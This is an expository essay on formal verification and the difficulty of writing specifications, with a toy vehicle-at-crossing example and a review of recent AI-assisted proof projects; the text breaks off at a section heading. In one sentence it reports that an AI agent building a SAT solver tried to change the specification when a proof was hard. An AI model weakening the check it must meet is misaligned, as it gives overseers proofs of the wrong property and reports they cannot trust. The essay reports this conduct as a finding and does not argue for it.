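# Formal verification and the missing specification: why rules for machines are rarely written down, and how they are inferred from behaviour

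## What formal verification needs and what it returns

In formal verification, engineers use mathematical proof, usually with a computer doing most of the work, to check whether a system behaves as it should. Testing covers only some inputs, while a proof covers all inputs or all possible behaviours. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) names Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that use such methods. Over the decades, engineers have applied them to processors, telephone switches, train protection and aircraft software. Researchers would now like to extend them to robots and self-driving vehicles, which is harder, partly because these machines work among people.

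A proof of correctness shows that a system meets a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, which somebody has to supply. In *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, Neider and Roy (2025) call the assumption that a usable specification exists "often unrealistic". For much of what people expect of a car or a household robot, nobody seems to have written the rules down. This has led to interest in specification mining, which infers a likely specification from observed behaviour or other existing material. What mining must produce depends on what verification takes as input.

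### Three inputs and one answer

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe the standard procedure as one with three inputs:

- the system model S, a mathematical description of how the system behaves;
- the environment model E, a mathematical description of what the surroundings, including people, may do;
- the specification Φ.

The verifier checks whether S, running in E, satisfies Φ, and returns a yes or a no. A no typically comes with a counterexample, which is a trace (a step-by-step record of one run of the system) that the models allow and that violates the specification. Some tools also provide a proof when the answer is yes.

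Engineers often learn more from the counterexample than from the verdict. *Formal Methods*, a 1996 survey by Clarke and Wing, describes a data-link controller at a Bell Labs design centre in Madrid. The design was almost finished and nobody expected errors. Within five hours the verification team had specified six properties and proved five of them. The sixth failed, exposing a bug that would at least have reduced the channel's throughput and more likely have caused lost transmissions. Many hours of simulation had missed it. Identifying the error and proposing a fix took a few minutes.

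In classic cases like this one, S is easy to obtain because the engineers already have the circuit description or program. E is harder because nobody knows exactly what the outside world will do. Engineers usually let the environment do anything within a few stated constraints, and check that Φ holds in every case. Such a model is over-approximate, meaning that it includes behaviours that could never occur. This errs on the safe side, because if Φ holds for every behaviour in the model, it also holds for the real ones. However, the verifier can raise false alarms by reporting counterexamples that depend on impossible behaviour.

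For a device driver, engineers can usually tolerate the spurious bug reports that result from modelling the environment as capable of more than it really is. Seshia and colleagues doubt that this approach suits a vehicle in rush-hour traffic, where it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, and where such a model would produce an overwhelming number of spurious reports. Engineers could instead learn a model of drivers and pedestrians from data, but flaws in the data would then undermine the proof.

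### Traces and linear temporal logic

Checking a specification by machine requires a language to write it in, and that language starts from a simple model of what a program does. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states. If the program ends, its last state repeats forever. A property is then a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if every sequence it can produce belongs to the set.

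Nobody can list an infinite set of infinite sequences, so engineers describe it with a formula. The most common language for this is linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about the order of events. It starts from basic propositions that are true or false at each step, for example p for "a pedestrian is on the crossing". To the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) it adds operators about time:

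- X p, "next": p holds at the next step.
- F p, "eventually": p holds now or at some later step.
- G p, "always": p holds now and at every later step.
- p U q, "until": q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that.

Vardi's *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic* gives the example G(request → (request U grant)), which means that whenever someone makes a request, the request stays in place until the system grants it, and the system eventually does. Operators can also nest. G F p means that p recurs forever, whereas F G p means that from some moment on p always holds. These two are easy to confuse in English, and a fair part of the logic's appeal is that it keeps them distinct.

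### A vehicle approaches a crossing

A toy example shows how the three inputs interact. A vehicle starts three cells away from a pedestrian crossing and moves one cell per step. When it detects a pedestrian on the crossing it cannot stop at once. It rolls one more cell, then stands still until the crossing is clear. That is S. The specification is that vehicle and pedestrian are never on the crossing together. With v for "the vehicle is on the crossing", this becomes

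Φ = G ¬(v ∧ p).

Φ concerns the vehicle as a whole and has no term for the camera or the software behind it. Seshia and colleagues recommend this kind of system-level requirement. Their own example, that a moving vehicle must keep a minimum distance from any object, is about as easy to write down as Φ.

What remains is E. Suppose first that people may step onto the crossing, or off it, at any moment. The answer is then no, and the verifier might return this counterexample:

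| Step | Distance to crossing | Pedestrian on crossing? | What the vehicle does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 cells | no | moves one cell |
| 1 | 2 cells | no | moves one cell |
| 2 | 1 cell | yes, just stepped out | rolls one more cell |
| 3 | on the crossing | yes | too late |

The answer changes to yes if people step out only when the vehicle is at least two cells away. If someone appears when the distance is two, the vehicle rolls to distance one and waits there. If nobody has appeared by distance two, nobody will until the vehicle has passed.

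The vehicle and the rule are the same in both cases, which differ only in whether pedestrians are assumed to leave a gap of two cells. In a real project, there is a good chance that no one has written this assumption down. It may be true of most adults at a quiet crossing but false of children outside a school, and reasoning about the vehicle's brakes can't settle the question.

The permissive model is the more cautious choice, but it also allows a run in which a person walks onto the crossing while the vehicle is already standing on it. If that run counts as a violation, no vehicle that ever uses the crossing can pass. The engineers therefore have to assume something about how people behave, though how much they should assume remains open.

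As a partial solution, Seshia and colleagues suggest finding assumptions about the environment that are strong enough to guarantee Φ, and having the system monitor them while it runs. This isn't enough here, because a monitor for the two-cell assumption would report a breach just as someone steps out one cell ahead of the vehicle, too late for it to stop. A useful assumption would have to concern something the vehicle can detect earlier, such as a person walking towards the kerb, and somebody would then have to find out how people behave when they walk towards a kerb.

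### How a model checker finds the answer

Pen and paper are enough for three cells and one pedestrian. For anything larger, the classic automatic method is model checking, which two groups developed independently in the 1980s. It applies when the model has finitely many states. Vardi presents one version as follows.

1. Negate the formula. "Always not (v and p)" becomes F(v ∧ p), "eventually v and p". The traces that satisfy the negation are exactly the traces that break the specification.

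2. Turn the negated formula into an automaton, a small abstract machine that reads a trace one step at a time and moves between a handful of states. It accepts an infinite trace if it passes through one of its "accepting" states infinitely often. For the crossing, two states will do, "not yet" and "it has happened". The automaton leaves "not yet" when it reads a step in which v and p are both true, and it stays in "it has happened", the accepting state, for ever after.

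3. Combine the automaton with the model of vehicle and pedestrian. Each state of the combination is a pair: a situation on the road, and the state that the automaton is in. The two halves move in lockstep. A run that the automaton accepts is therefore a run that the model can produce and that also breaks the specification.

4. Search the combination for such a run. In practice, this means looking for an accepting state that the model can reach from the start and can then return to again and again. If the search finds one, the path to it is the counterexample. If it finds none, the specification holds in every run.

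Negating the formula Φ turns the question of whether every trace obeys the rule into a search for a single trace that breaks it, which a computer can carry out on a finite graph. Vardi points out that negating Φ before building the automaton also limits the blow-up in size to a single exponential, whereas building the automaton for Φ and then complementing it would cause a doubly exponential one.

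Under the permissive model of pedestrians, the search reaches the situation at step 3 of the table, where the automaton switches to "it has happened". Under the two-cell assumption there are seven situations to visit: distance three with the crossing clear; distance two, clear or occupied; distance one, clear or occupied; on the crossing with nobody else there; and past it. The automaton switches in none of them, and because these are all the situations that can arise, this proves that the rule is never broken under that assumption.

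A model checker's running time grows in proportion to the size of the model and exponentially with the length of the formula. Vardi reports that researchers consider this reasonable because formulas tend to be short. Models tend to be large, though, since each additional yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. This is called state explosion, and much of the research in the field has been on ways to get around it. According to Clarke and Wing, by 1996 model checkers routinely handled designs with 100 to 200 state variables, and researchers had checked systems with 10^120 reachable states by storing sets of states in compressed form.

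### A vehicle that never moves

A vehicle that stays parked at distance three satisfies Φ trivially. It never shares the crossing with anyone, whatever pedestrians do, so the model checker returns a yes. The specification is incomplete, and computer scientists have standard terms for what it lacks.

A safety property, in the informal version that Alpern and Schneider start from, rules out some "bad thing". Their examples include deadlock, and two processes entering a critical section at the same time. A liveness property demands some "good thing", such as that a program finishes or that every request eventually receives service. Their formal definitions depend on what one can tell from the beginning of a run:

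- P is a safety property if every trace that violates P has a finite beginning that no continuation can rescue. Once the bad thing has happened, it has happened.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning whatsoever has some continuation that satisfies P. However badly things have gone so far, the good thing may still come.

"Never on the crossing together" is a safety property. The parked vehicle lacks liveness. The natural candidate for a liveness property is F past, "eventually the vehicle is past the crossing", which the parked vehicle fails, as it should.

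The original vehicle fails this requirement too. E allows a pedestrian to step out when the vehicle is two cells away and never leave, in which case the vehicle rolls to distance one and waits forever. This counterexample differs in kind from the one in the table. Tripakis (2019) notes in *Formal Specification*, a set of lecture slides, that a safety violation has a finite error trace and a liveness violation has an infinite one. An observer could not declare the requirement broken at any step, because the pedestrian might leave at the next. A model checker reports such a run as a path that leads into a loop.

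The repair is to make another assumption about people, that they leave the crossing clear again and again (G F ¬p), so that the vehicle does get past. The assumption seems reasonable, since nobody stays on a crossing forever, but the resulting guarantee is of little use because "eventually" has no time limit. Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues (2018), in *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems*, remark that such a property may upset clients who want a response within their lifetime. Passengers will want a deadline, say sixty steps. A deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, because after sixty steps without success nothing that happens later can satisfy it. It also requires a stronger assumption, an upper limit on how long people occupy the crossing. Neither the deadline nor the limit comes from the vehicle's design documents.

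Alpern and Schneider prove that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The smallest safety property that contains P may also allow traces outside P. The property that excludes only those extra traces is a liveness property, and a trace is in P exactly when it satisfies both. For example, p U q ("p until q") combines the safety requirement that p does not lapse before q occurs with the liveness requirement that q does occur. The theorem is a reminder to look for both kinds of requirement when writing or inferring a specification, since a parked vehicle can satisfy every prohibition.

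### Signals, thresholds and robustness

The toy example uses cells and steps, but real vehicles produce measurements that change over time, such as a gap in metres, a speed or a braking force. Maler and Ničković (2004) introduced signal temporal logic (STL) for such data in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*. STL extends LTL by allowing basic propositions to be comparisons with a number, such as "gap ≥ 20", and temporal operators to carry a time window. F[0,5] means "at some point within the next 5 time units", and G[0,5] means "throughout the next 5 time units". STL has no "next" operator, because in continuous time no moment comes immediately after another.

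A later paper by Maler and Ničković has a typical example from electronics. A signal x must always stay below 6 in absolute value. Moreover, whenever a trigger switches on, the absolute value of x must drop below 1 within 600 time units and then stay there for at least 300. As a formula:

G(|x| < 6) ∧ G(trigger rises → F[0,600] G[0,300] (|x| < 1)).

Most of the rule's meaning is in four numbers. Changing 600 to 60 keeps the rule's form, but a circuit that passed may now fail.

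STL can also measure how strongly a signal satisfies or violates a formula. This measure, called robustness, is positive when the signal satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it. Nesterini's doctoral thesis, *Specification Mining for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), gives the rules for calculating it. The robustness of a comparison is its margin, so "gap ≥ 20" has a robustness of the gap minus 20. "Not" flips the sign. "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the lowest value over the time window, and "eventually" takes the highest.

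Suppose a vehicle records gaps of 30, 22, 18 and 25 metres to the car in front, and the rule is "always at least 20 metres", or G(gap ≥ 20). The margins are 10, 2, −2 and 5. The robustness of an "always" rule is the lowest margin, here −2, which means the vehicle broke the rule and was 2 metres short at its worst moment.

If a signal satisfies a formula with robustness k, any signal that stays less than k away from it at every moment also satisfies the formula. The same holds for violations. In the example, a sensor that is off by less than 2 metres at each reading cannot have made a compliant vehicle appear to break the rule. Robustness is therefore useful when measurements are noisy. It also helps algorithms that search for formulas or counterexamples, because they can use it to check whether a change brings them closer to their goal, which they couldn't do with only a result of "false".

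The score depends only on the worst moment, so a vehicle whose following distance drops to 18 metres for an instant and one that stays at 18 metres for an hour both score −2. And if a formula joins a condition in metres to one in kilometres per hour, taking the smaller of the two scores compares quantities that have no common unit, unless someone has decided how to scale them.

### Other ways to check a system

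Model checking has several relatives, which differ mainly in what they cover and what they demand from the user.

In theorem proving, both the system and the property are formulas in a logic, and the task is to derive the property from axioms step by step. This works even when the system has infinitely many states. For the crossing, one could prove the result for a road of any length by showing that whenever someone is on the crossing, the vehicle is either at least two cells away or has already stopped at least one cell away. Every possible step preserves this condition, so it always holds. Finding the condition is the hard part. Clarke and Wing described interactive proving in 1996 as slow and often error-prone, though they added that the user often gains valuable insight from the process. In their example, three people spent about nine weeks on a proof about an AMD processor's division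 routine, and the work exposed gaps and mistakes in the designer's initial informal proof.

Reachability analysis suits systems that move continuously. It computes every state the system can reach from given starting conditions within a given time, or a somewhat larger set that is easier to calculate, and checks that none of these states is forbidden. For example, one could compute every position a braking vehicle might occupy over the next three seconds and check whether any is on the crossing. Nesterini notes that existing tools handle only particular classes of system. SpaceEx, a well-known tool, requires both the motion and the conditions for switching between modes to be linear.

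Nesterini also considers all these exhaustive methods often impractical for complex machines in unpredictable surroundings. Bartocci and colleagues go further, writing that for systems that interact with the physical world, "complete formal verification is impossible, if not meaningless", because no practically exact model exists of anything outside the computer. In practice, engineers simulate many scenarios and check each one.

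A runtime monitor is a program that checks a specification while the system is running. The same program can check simulated runs before the system exists. A monitor needs neither S nor E because it checks whatever trace it is given, but it covers only the runs it observes. A month without an alarm at the crossing is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the system will meet the specification when a child runs out the following month.

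Monitors also have to work with recordings that end, whereas LTL was originally defined over infinite traces. If a recording stops while the vehicle is still waiting, it is unclear whether the vehicle violated "eventually past the crossing". Under one common convention, which Bartocci and colleagues adopt, "eventually" is false if the event has not occurred by the end of the recording, and "always" is true if no violation has occurred by then. Other conventions add a third verdict, "inconclusive". The choice of convention also affects specification mining, which uses finite recordings too, because it determines which formulas fit the data.

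All of the methods need Φ. Even a monitor, which can work without a model of the vehicle or of pedestrians, needs a statement of what would count as going wrong.

### Verification and validation

When the checker returns a yes, it has verified that the system meets the specification. Engineers distinguish this from validation, which is checking whether the specification is the right one. Everything so far has concerned verification, and a proof can be flawless even if nobody would have wanted the specification, as the parked vehicle shows.

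Stating requirements precisely can expose faults in them. Clarke and Wing describe a 1989–1992 project at AT&T in which five "verification engineers" translated 145 requirements for a telephone protocol into temporal logic and checked the design against them. They found 112 errors in the design, and about 55% of the original requirements turned out to be logically inconsistent. Those requirements came from professionals in a mature industry, working on a system made of software and wires, which suggests that rules for good behaviour in traffic will not be easy to write down.

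A computer can detect inconsistency without knowing what anyone intended. The same is true of a few other symptoms of a bad formula, such as being true of every possible trace. But a consistent specification may still leave out what matters. For example, the crossing rule and the liveness requirement together permit a vehicle to drive on whenever the crossing is empty, however long somebody has been waiting at the kerb. That person might reasonably expect to be let across, but the formula has no term for a waiting person, so no proof or counterexample will reveal the omission.

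The environment model needs validation just as much. Wing writes the verification task as E, M ⊨ P (the system M, in environment E, satisfies the property P) and observes that one has to assume E and P are correct, even if attempting the proof later leads the engineers to change them. If E assumes that pedestrians never step out, every vehicle satisfies the safety rule, even one without brakes. People tend not to investigate a successful proof, so an assumption that is too favourable can go unnoticed, whereas a model that allows too much can produce false alarms, which at least prompt someone to check it.

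Validation cannot be another proof, because there is no formal object to compare Φ and E with. Φ has to match what people want, and E what they do. Engineers know both only partly, and putting even that much into formulas takes so much work that they seldom try.

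## Why engineers seldom write formal specifications

Preparing the inputs for a verifier can take far longer than running it. Rozier, in *Specification*, reports figures from two studies of an automated air traffic control system. In the first, the team spent over 100 person-hours preparing the inputs, and model checking took less than 10 hours of computing. The follow-up study covered a more complex version of the system, with many possible designs. The team spent over 1,000 person-hours preparing the inputs, and the resulting 1,620 checks took about five minutes each, or roughly 135 hours of computing in total.

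Those person-hours went into system models as well as specifications, and Rozier doesn't say how many went into each. Rozier sees some hope of reducing the work of modelling, because synthesis algorithms can construct a system model automatically from an LTL formula, though somebody still has to supply the formula.

### Skills, agreement and money

A post on the blog Netverify reviews the difficulties that Axel van Lamsweerde, a specialist in software requirements, listed two decades earlier. Customers, domain experts and programmers must first agree on which properties they want, despite their different backgrounds and vocabularies. Few of them know formal logic, and specification languages offer little guidance on how to proceed. The post applies his list to computer networks. Internet2, an American research network, has only about ten routers, yet its formal specification can contain thousands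 of predicates. In a commercial network, much of the intended behaviour has developed over years, and some of the engineers responsible for it have probably left.

Formulas are also hard to read. *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, documents a September 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, where Shahar Maoz, one of the organisers, presented an experiment in which 181 people had to work out what Boolean formulas meant. Removing negations and using fewer operators were among the changes that helped most. The formulas had no temporal operators, which make LTL even harder to read. Ammons, Bodik and Larus remarked in 2002 that programmers had long been reluctant to write specifications, and this difficulty may be part of the reason.

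Even a company that can hire the necessary experts may decide against formal methods. Galois, an American contract research firm, has spent years trying to sell them to industry. Its paper *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* reports that most sales calls end without a project. A client's budget might buy only "some definitions", because most of the benefit arrives with the proof of the main theorem, whereas a few extra tests will probably find a few bugs straight away. One maker of high-assurance systems saw no value in greater reliability, since it neither won nor lost sales because of it. It did care about compliance testing, which was slow and laborious but required before it could sell its product.

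Galois's account is based on its own sales calls rather than a survey, but it is more credible because Galois would have liked to hear the opposite. Wayne's *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* considers "it's too expensive" partly true but not much of an explanation, and a larger budget indeed wouldn't remove some obstacles.

### Requirements that arrive late

Rozier reports that even at NASA, designers complete some critical systems without ever producing what a formal methods researcher would recognise as a set of requirements. Other projects define requirements only in the testing phase, too late to influence the design. Requirements written early often mix how engineers have built the system, how it should behave and why it satisfies some regulation, "sometimes all in the same sentence". Before anyone can translate such a sentence into a formula, someone has to decide which parts of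 it are requirements.

Rozier cites estimates that engineers introduce 70% of faults in the early design phases but find 96.5% of faults during later integration and testing. Removing a fault in the final phases costs an estimated 300 to 1,000 times as much as removing it during early design.

Rozier lists six places from which specifications might come, none of which had become an industrial standard:

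| Possible source | How it would work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Human authorship | Designers learn to write formulas, or work with specialists who can | Steep learning curve, no automation |
| Natural language processing | Software translates English documents into LTL | Unstated assumptions; hard to tell whether the result matches what the designers meant |
| Specification mining | Software extracts behaviour from an existing system | Needs existing code |
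| Static analysis | Software maps every path through a program | Hard to separate normal use from exceptions |
| Learning from executions | Software compares recorded values with a library of fixed patterns | Depends heavily on which runs it has seen; may return irrelevant rules |
| Specification wizard | A semi-automatic tool leads the designer through the system | Similar tools failed to catch on |

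Specification mining, in the broad sense, includes learning from executions as well as extraction from code. Rozier finds the idea intriguing but points out that if the specification comes from the code, then in a sense the code is the specification, and engineers cannot extract anything until somebody has written the code. They could instead mine the previous version of a system, but they would then have to work out which of the old rules still apply.

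### The claim that there is nothing to write down

Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* argues that people couldn't write a specification for most systems even with enough time and skill. It contrasts a compiler with a web browser. A formally verified version of GCC, a widely used compiler, would be extremely expensive, but computer scientists know how to go about it because they have already built a verified compiler. They wouldn't know where to start with a formally verified web browser, because nobody can state formally what a web browser is.

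Galois thinks a useful specification is usually mathematically simple and easy to reason about. It describes what happens at a clear boundary between the system and the outside. Designers and users agree on it, and it changes little when the system does. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels (the small cores of some operating systems) fit this description well, and they are the famous successes of formal verification. Galois regards them as a tiny and unrepresentative niche. Outside a few such domains, it sees reason to believe that no precise and coherent specification can be written.

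Clients instead have too many informal specifications, which don't match. One client offers two slides, and another offers 7,000 pages of semi-structured prose. When Galois reports that a system departs from its documents, the client may reply that this doesn't matter, or that the team changed that part six months ago. When Galois asks whether the specification should allow some unusual behaviour, the client has often never thought about it.

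The essay's main example is PDF, the document format, which proved hard to formalise even though it has a well-maintained standard, a vast number of example files and many programs that read them. Galois spent several years trying in a project for DARPA, the American defence research agency. Users who can't open a file tend to blame the program, so every PDF reader repairs non-standard files, each in a slightly different way. As a result, two readers may interpret the same file differently. In a large collection, some files conform closely to the standard and some are known attacks, but Galois could not classify most of them as good or bad. Its finished specification matched neither the behaviour of real PDF readers nor the behaviour the researchers considered correct.

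This is good evidence that a written standard may not settle what counts as correct once everyone tolerates departures from it, but weaker evidence that no specification can exist. Somebody could impose a strict definition of PDF, though this would exclude a great many files that people use. Galois also accepts that most systems obey some formal specification in their core functions, and that problems arise outside the core. The claim is therefore strongest against complete specifications. Engineers may still be able to write a partial one, such as "vehicle and pedestrian are never on the crossing together", even for a system that nobody could specify in full.

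Experts also don't fully agree on what a specification is. Some participants at Dagstuhl took it to be a description of a program's expected behaviour, while others thought that almost any software artefact, including the code itself, could count as one. They agreed to discuss the properties a specification might have, such as being formal or readable, instead of defining the term.

### Components that learn

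Seshia and colleagues ask how one would specify the part of a self-driving vehicle that distinguishes people from other objects. For a program that sorts a list, one can define a correct result in terms of the list. A recogniser receives an array of pixel values, but whether its answer is correct depends on whether a person was in front of the camera, and no known formula over pixels expresses that. Engineers train a neural network on examples because they cannot write such a definition.

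At Dagstuhl, Ekaterina Komendantskaya called this the problem of "a missing spec", because learned components are produced by optimisation on data and come without a clear formal specification. Komendantskaya added that engineers can often draw one from what they already know. They may know the distance at which a car becomes unsafe, or the dose at which a drug does, and can require a neural network controller to respect that limit. Komendantskaya demonstrated this by verifying a simple autonomous car. The approach works best when the network's inputs are already meaningful quantities such as distances. For raw images, where such a formula is missing, Matthew Dwyer proposed training a second model to generate realistic inputs that fit a description in words, then checking the first system's response to them. This check covers only the generated images and relies on the second model having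 learned the description correctly.

Seshia and colleagues would rely on a system-level requirement such as Φ instead of specifying the recogniser exactly. A "likely specification" is enough for testing the recogniser, and engineers could obtain one by specification mining.

In the crossing example, the proof of Φ still depends on the recogniser, because the system model assumed that the vehicle detects a pedestrian at once. Suppose somebody steps out when the vehicle is two cells away, and the recogniser takes one step too long. The vehicle moves to distance one, detects the person, rolls one more cell and is on the crossing. Engineers can therefore use the rule for the whole vehicle to derive a requirement that the recogniser must detect anyone on the crossing without delay when the vehicle is at distance two. The timing in this requirement is exact, but "anyone on the crossing" still refers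 to the street and not to the image. Engineers can test the requirement on labelled recordings, but to prove it for every possible image, they would need a definition of a person in terms of the image, which they lack.

### Where specifications pay off

In some fields engineers do write specifications. *It's the Specification, Stupid!*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, calls specification the Achilles' heel of formal verification, but reports that engineers now verify complex microprocessors, real-time operating systems and cryptographic libraries almost routinely. It estimates that eight to ten "big specifications" for core parts of the world's software would take 100 to 120 person-years. That is little work for an industry of this size, though most of the candidates are the kind of system Galois considers naturally suited to the method.

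The best-known examples are seL4, a microkernel, and CompCert, a C compiler. For seL4, the specification is an abstract model of the kernel, and the proof shows that the C code matches it. For CompCert, it is roughly that the compiled program behaves as the source program does. Both proofs took a great deal of work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the figures for seL4 as of 2009: 8,700 lines of C, 200,000 lines of proof code and 20 person-years of work. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the seL4 team needed about a person-year to re-verify the kernel after adding one feature.

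Rozier notes that the American aviation regulator's standards, including DO-178C, incorporate formal specification and verification. NASA's LADEE mission to the Moon also began its software development by specifying requirements, then generated code from verified models. But Kleppmann considers formal methods uncommon even among engineers who work on aircraft and medical devices, so we can't infer everyday practice from the standards.

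Amazon Web Services may be the world's largest user of automated reasoning, according to Michael Whalen, who works there and spoke at Dagstuhl. Whalen said a "grand challenge" remains in writing specifications that span many small services and let engineers prove something customers care about. Individual components seem easier to specify than what they should achieve together. For a self-driving vehicle, Seshia and colleagues expect the behaviour of the whole to be easier to specify than that of its components.

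Writing a specification can be worthwhile even without a proof. Galois calls it a cliché of the field that writing the specification uncovers most of the bugs. The telephone project at AT&T, with its many inconsistent requirements, fits this view, as does a recent case discussed in *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026). Boris Cherny of Anthropic had the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the code of a software kit in Lean, a proof assistant, and sometimes in TLA+, a language for specifying concurrent systems. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of proposed changes that fixed bugs and race conditions (errors that depend on the timing of events). Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, accept that the bugs were real but stress that such a run does not establish that the code is correct.

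Finding bugs early weakens the complaint that the benefits of formal methods come too late, but it does little to persuade clients who already expect bugs and accept them.

### What cheap proof has changed

A rival explanation for the shortage of specifications is that engineers had little use for them while proofs took too much work. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, takes this view in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, writing that good engineers "know what they want to build" but lacked the resources to prove it correct. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) likewise attributes the rarity of verified software to the effort of writing proofs by hand. If this explanation is right, specifications should become more common, and useful, as proofs become easier to produce.

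Proofs now take much less human effort. An AI agent translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean with minimal human guidance and proved that, for inputs under a gigabyte, decompressing compressed data always returns the original. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a project in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). In November, *SafeJIT* (2026) presented a small just-in-time compiler, verified down to the machine code, that AI agents wrote and proved in four weeks under one researcher's guidance. SafeJIT's four weeks and seL4's 20 person-years are not directly comparable because the systems differ, but no plausible adjustment would close a gap that large.

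Short specifications can achieve a lot in such projects. The zlib theorem, for example, fits in a few lines. But it is incomplete, since a program that stored its input without compressing it would satisfy the theorem, just as the parked vehicle satisfies Φ.

AI does less well when it also has to write the specification. In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave four models 400 programming problems in four languages. For each problem, the model turned a requirement in English into a formal specification, wrote a program and tried to get the program through a verifier. On average, 71% of the programs passed, but only 44% passed with a specification that covered everything on the researchers' list of obligations. The other 27% passed against an incomplete specification.

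The researchers then tried a more complex method, which extracts the requirements one at a time and repairs failed programs. The best model with this method, Claude Sonnet 5, fully solved 65.5% of the problems. When the researchers supplied a correct specification, the same model produced verified programs for 91% of the C problems and all of the Java, Rust and Python problems. Qian and colleagues warn against attributing the whole difference to specification errors, because a supplied specification also gives the model extra information and changes what it has to prove. Better specifications can also be harder to satisfy. For one model working in Rust, average coverage of the requirements rose from 70% to 76%, while the number of verified programs fell from 91 to 60 out of 100.

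Programs can even pass verification when almost nothing has been specified. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an existing method for generating programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs on one benchmark. Of those accepted, only 1.9% had a guarantee that referred to a separately stated specification, and 94.7% had no guarantee about their results. For most of them, the verifier checked little more than that the program was well formed and would terminate. Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people report such results rather than the method, whose prompt included no request for guarantees. They add that a guarantee can be meaningful without referring to a separate specification.

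Their own system requires the reference, yet 11.5% of its verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. Not all of these failures necessarily come from bad specifications, but a small example shows how a bad specification can let a wrong program pass verification. If the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the specification requires only that the result not be negative, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 can still be proved correct.

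*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) compared two ways of using AI to judge whether a program meets its requirement. In the first, the AI wrote a formal specification and a verifier checked the program against it. In the second, the AI reasoned informally. The first was less reliable, mainly because it rejected many correct programs, and the study concluded that the main bottleneck is getting specifications that are faithful to the requirements. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports that security software written and proved by AI agents contained an encoder that was correct for only one set of parameters, a defect the proof did not catch.

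*Are we formal proofs yet?* (Spiwack, 2026) describes building a small SAT solver (a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true) by writing only the specifications and leaving the code and proofs to an AI agent. Spiwack, who has a doctorate in the field, found the solver itself easy to specify. But the main invariant, a condition the program must preserve at every step, ran to about 50 lines, and Spiwack forgot parts of it at first. Spiwack writes that the parser and the command-line interface "don't really admit a specification", whereas Galois's list counts parsers among the easy cases. The agent also tried to change the specification when a proof was difficult. Spiwack concluded that writing the program by hand, without proofs, would probably have been quicker.

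Large projects can catch some of these errors automatically. In a verification of xv6, a small operating system, AI agents wrote 1.6 million lines of proof code, including most of the specifications for individual functions. According to *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), people don't have to trust all of these specifications, because the proof of the overall theorem fails if the specifications of two parts conflict. But they still have to trust the overall theorem, because there is no higher-level theorem to check it against.

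Obstacles other than specification also remain. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* describes dozens of incompatible formalisations of C, which make it hard to combine proofs from different projects. Kleppmann predicted in 2025 that the challenge would move to specification, and counted this as progress because writing a specification is far easier than writing a proof by hand. As a shortcut, De Moura suggests writing a slow program that is obviously correct, then having the AI write a fast one and prove that the two are equivalent.

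The bottleneck seems to have moved, but the benchmarks measure only part of it. The AI translates a requirement that somebody has already settled, and its answer is checked against hidden tests or a list of obligations. The more elaborate method of Qian and colleagues improved the results, and better models may well improve them further, but the benchmarks don't test whether an AI can decide what the requirement should be. At Dagstuhl, Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed presented preliminary results from a study in which people and AI agents had to design search-and-rescue drones from an open-ended brief. The agents produced well-formed documents but settled on details too early and lost track of the context. Castillo-Effen called the results "specifictions". The human designers drew on knowledge that nobody had written down, and kept reformulating the problem until its meaning was stable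 enough to formalise.

De Moura's shortcut is also of little use for a vehicle at a crossing, because nobody has a slow but obviously correct program for driving among people. The nearest equivalent is a careful human driver, who can show what to do at a particular crossing but may not be able to state the rule.

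## Why the rules that people follow are not written out

People can play several roles in the verification of a self-driving car, and they come without a specification in all of them. The car is expected to behave roughly as a careful human driver would, so human conduct determines part of the specification Φ. The car also shares the road with other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, and what they may do belongs in the environment model E. Seshia and colleagues point out that when a person and a computer share the controls, the person may be part of the system too.

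In *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?*, Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2021) surveyed 116 people, recruited online in the US and Canada, about a self-driving golf cart that carries passengers through a mall or an airport terminal. Half imagined walking near the cart and half riding on it. In one of the nine sketched situations, the cart comes up behind a pedestrian who has other people on one side and traffic pylons on the other. Participants in the pedestrian role mostly said they would move right to clear the way, while those in the passenger role mostly wanted the cart to stay behind the pedestrian.

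The pedestrians' answer belongs in E because it describes what people around the cart will do, while the passengers' answer belongs in Φ. In eleven comments, passengers explained that the cart shouldn't rely on people getting out of its way, which amounts to telling the designers to leave that assumption out of E. The answers were about sketches, and people facing a real cart might act differently, but nobody had written down even this much before the survey.

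### Skill and common sense

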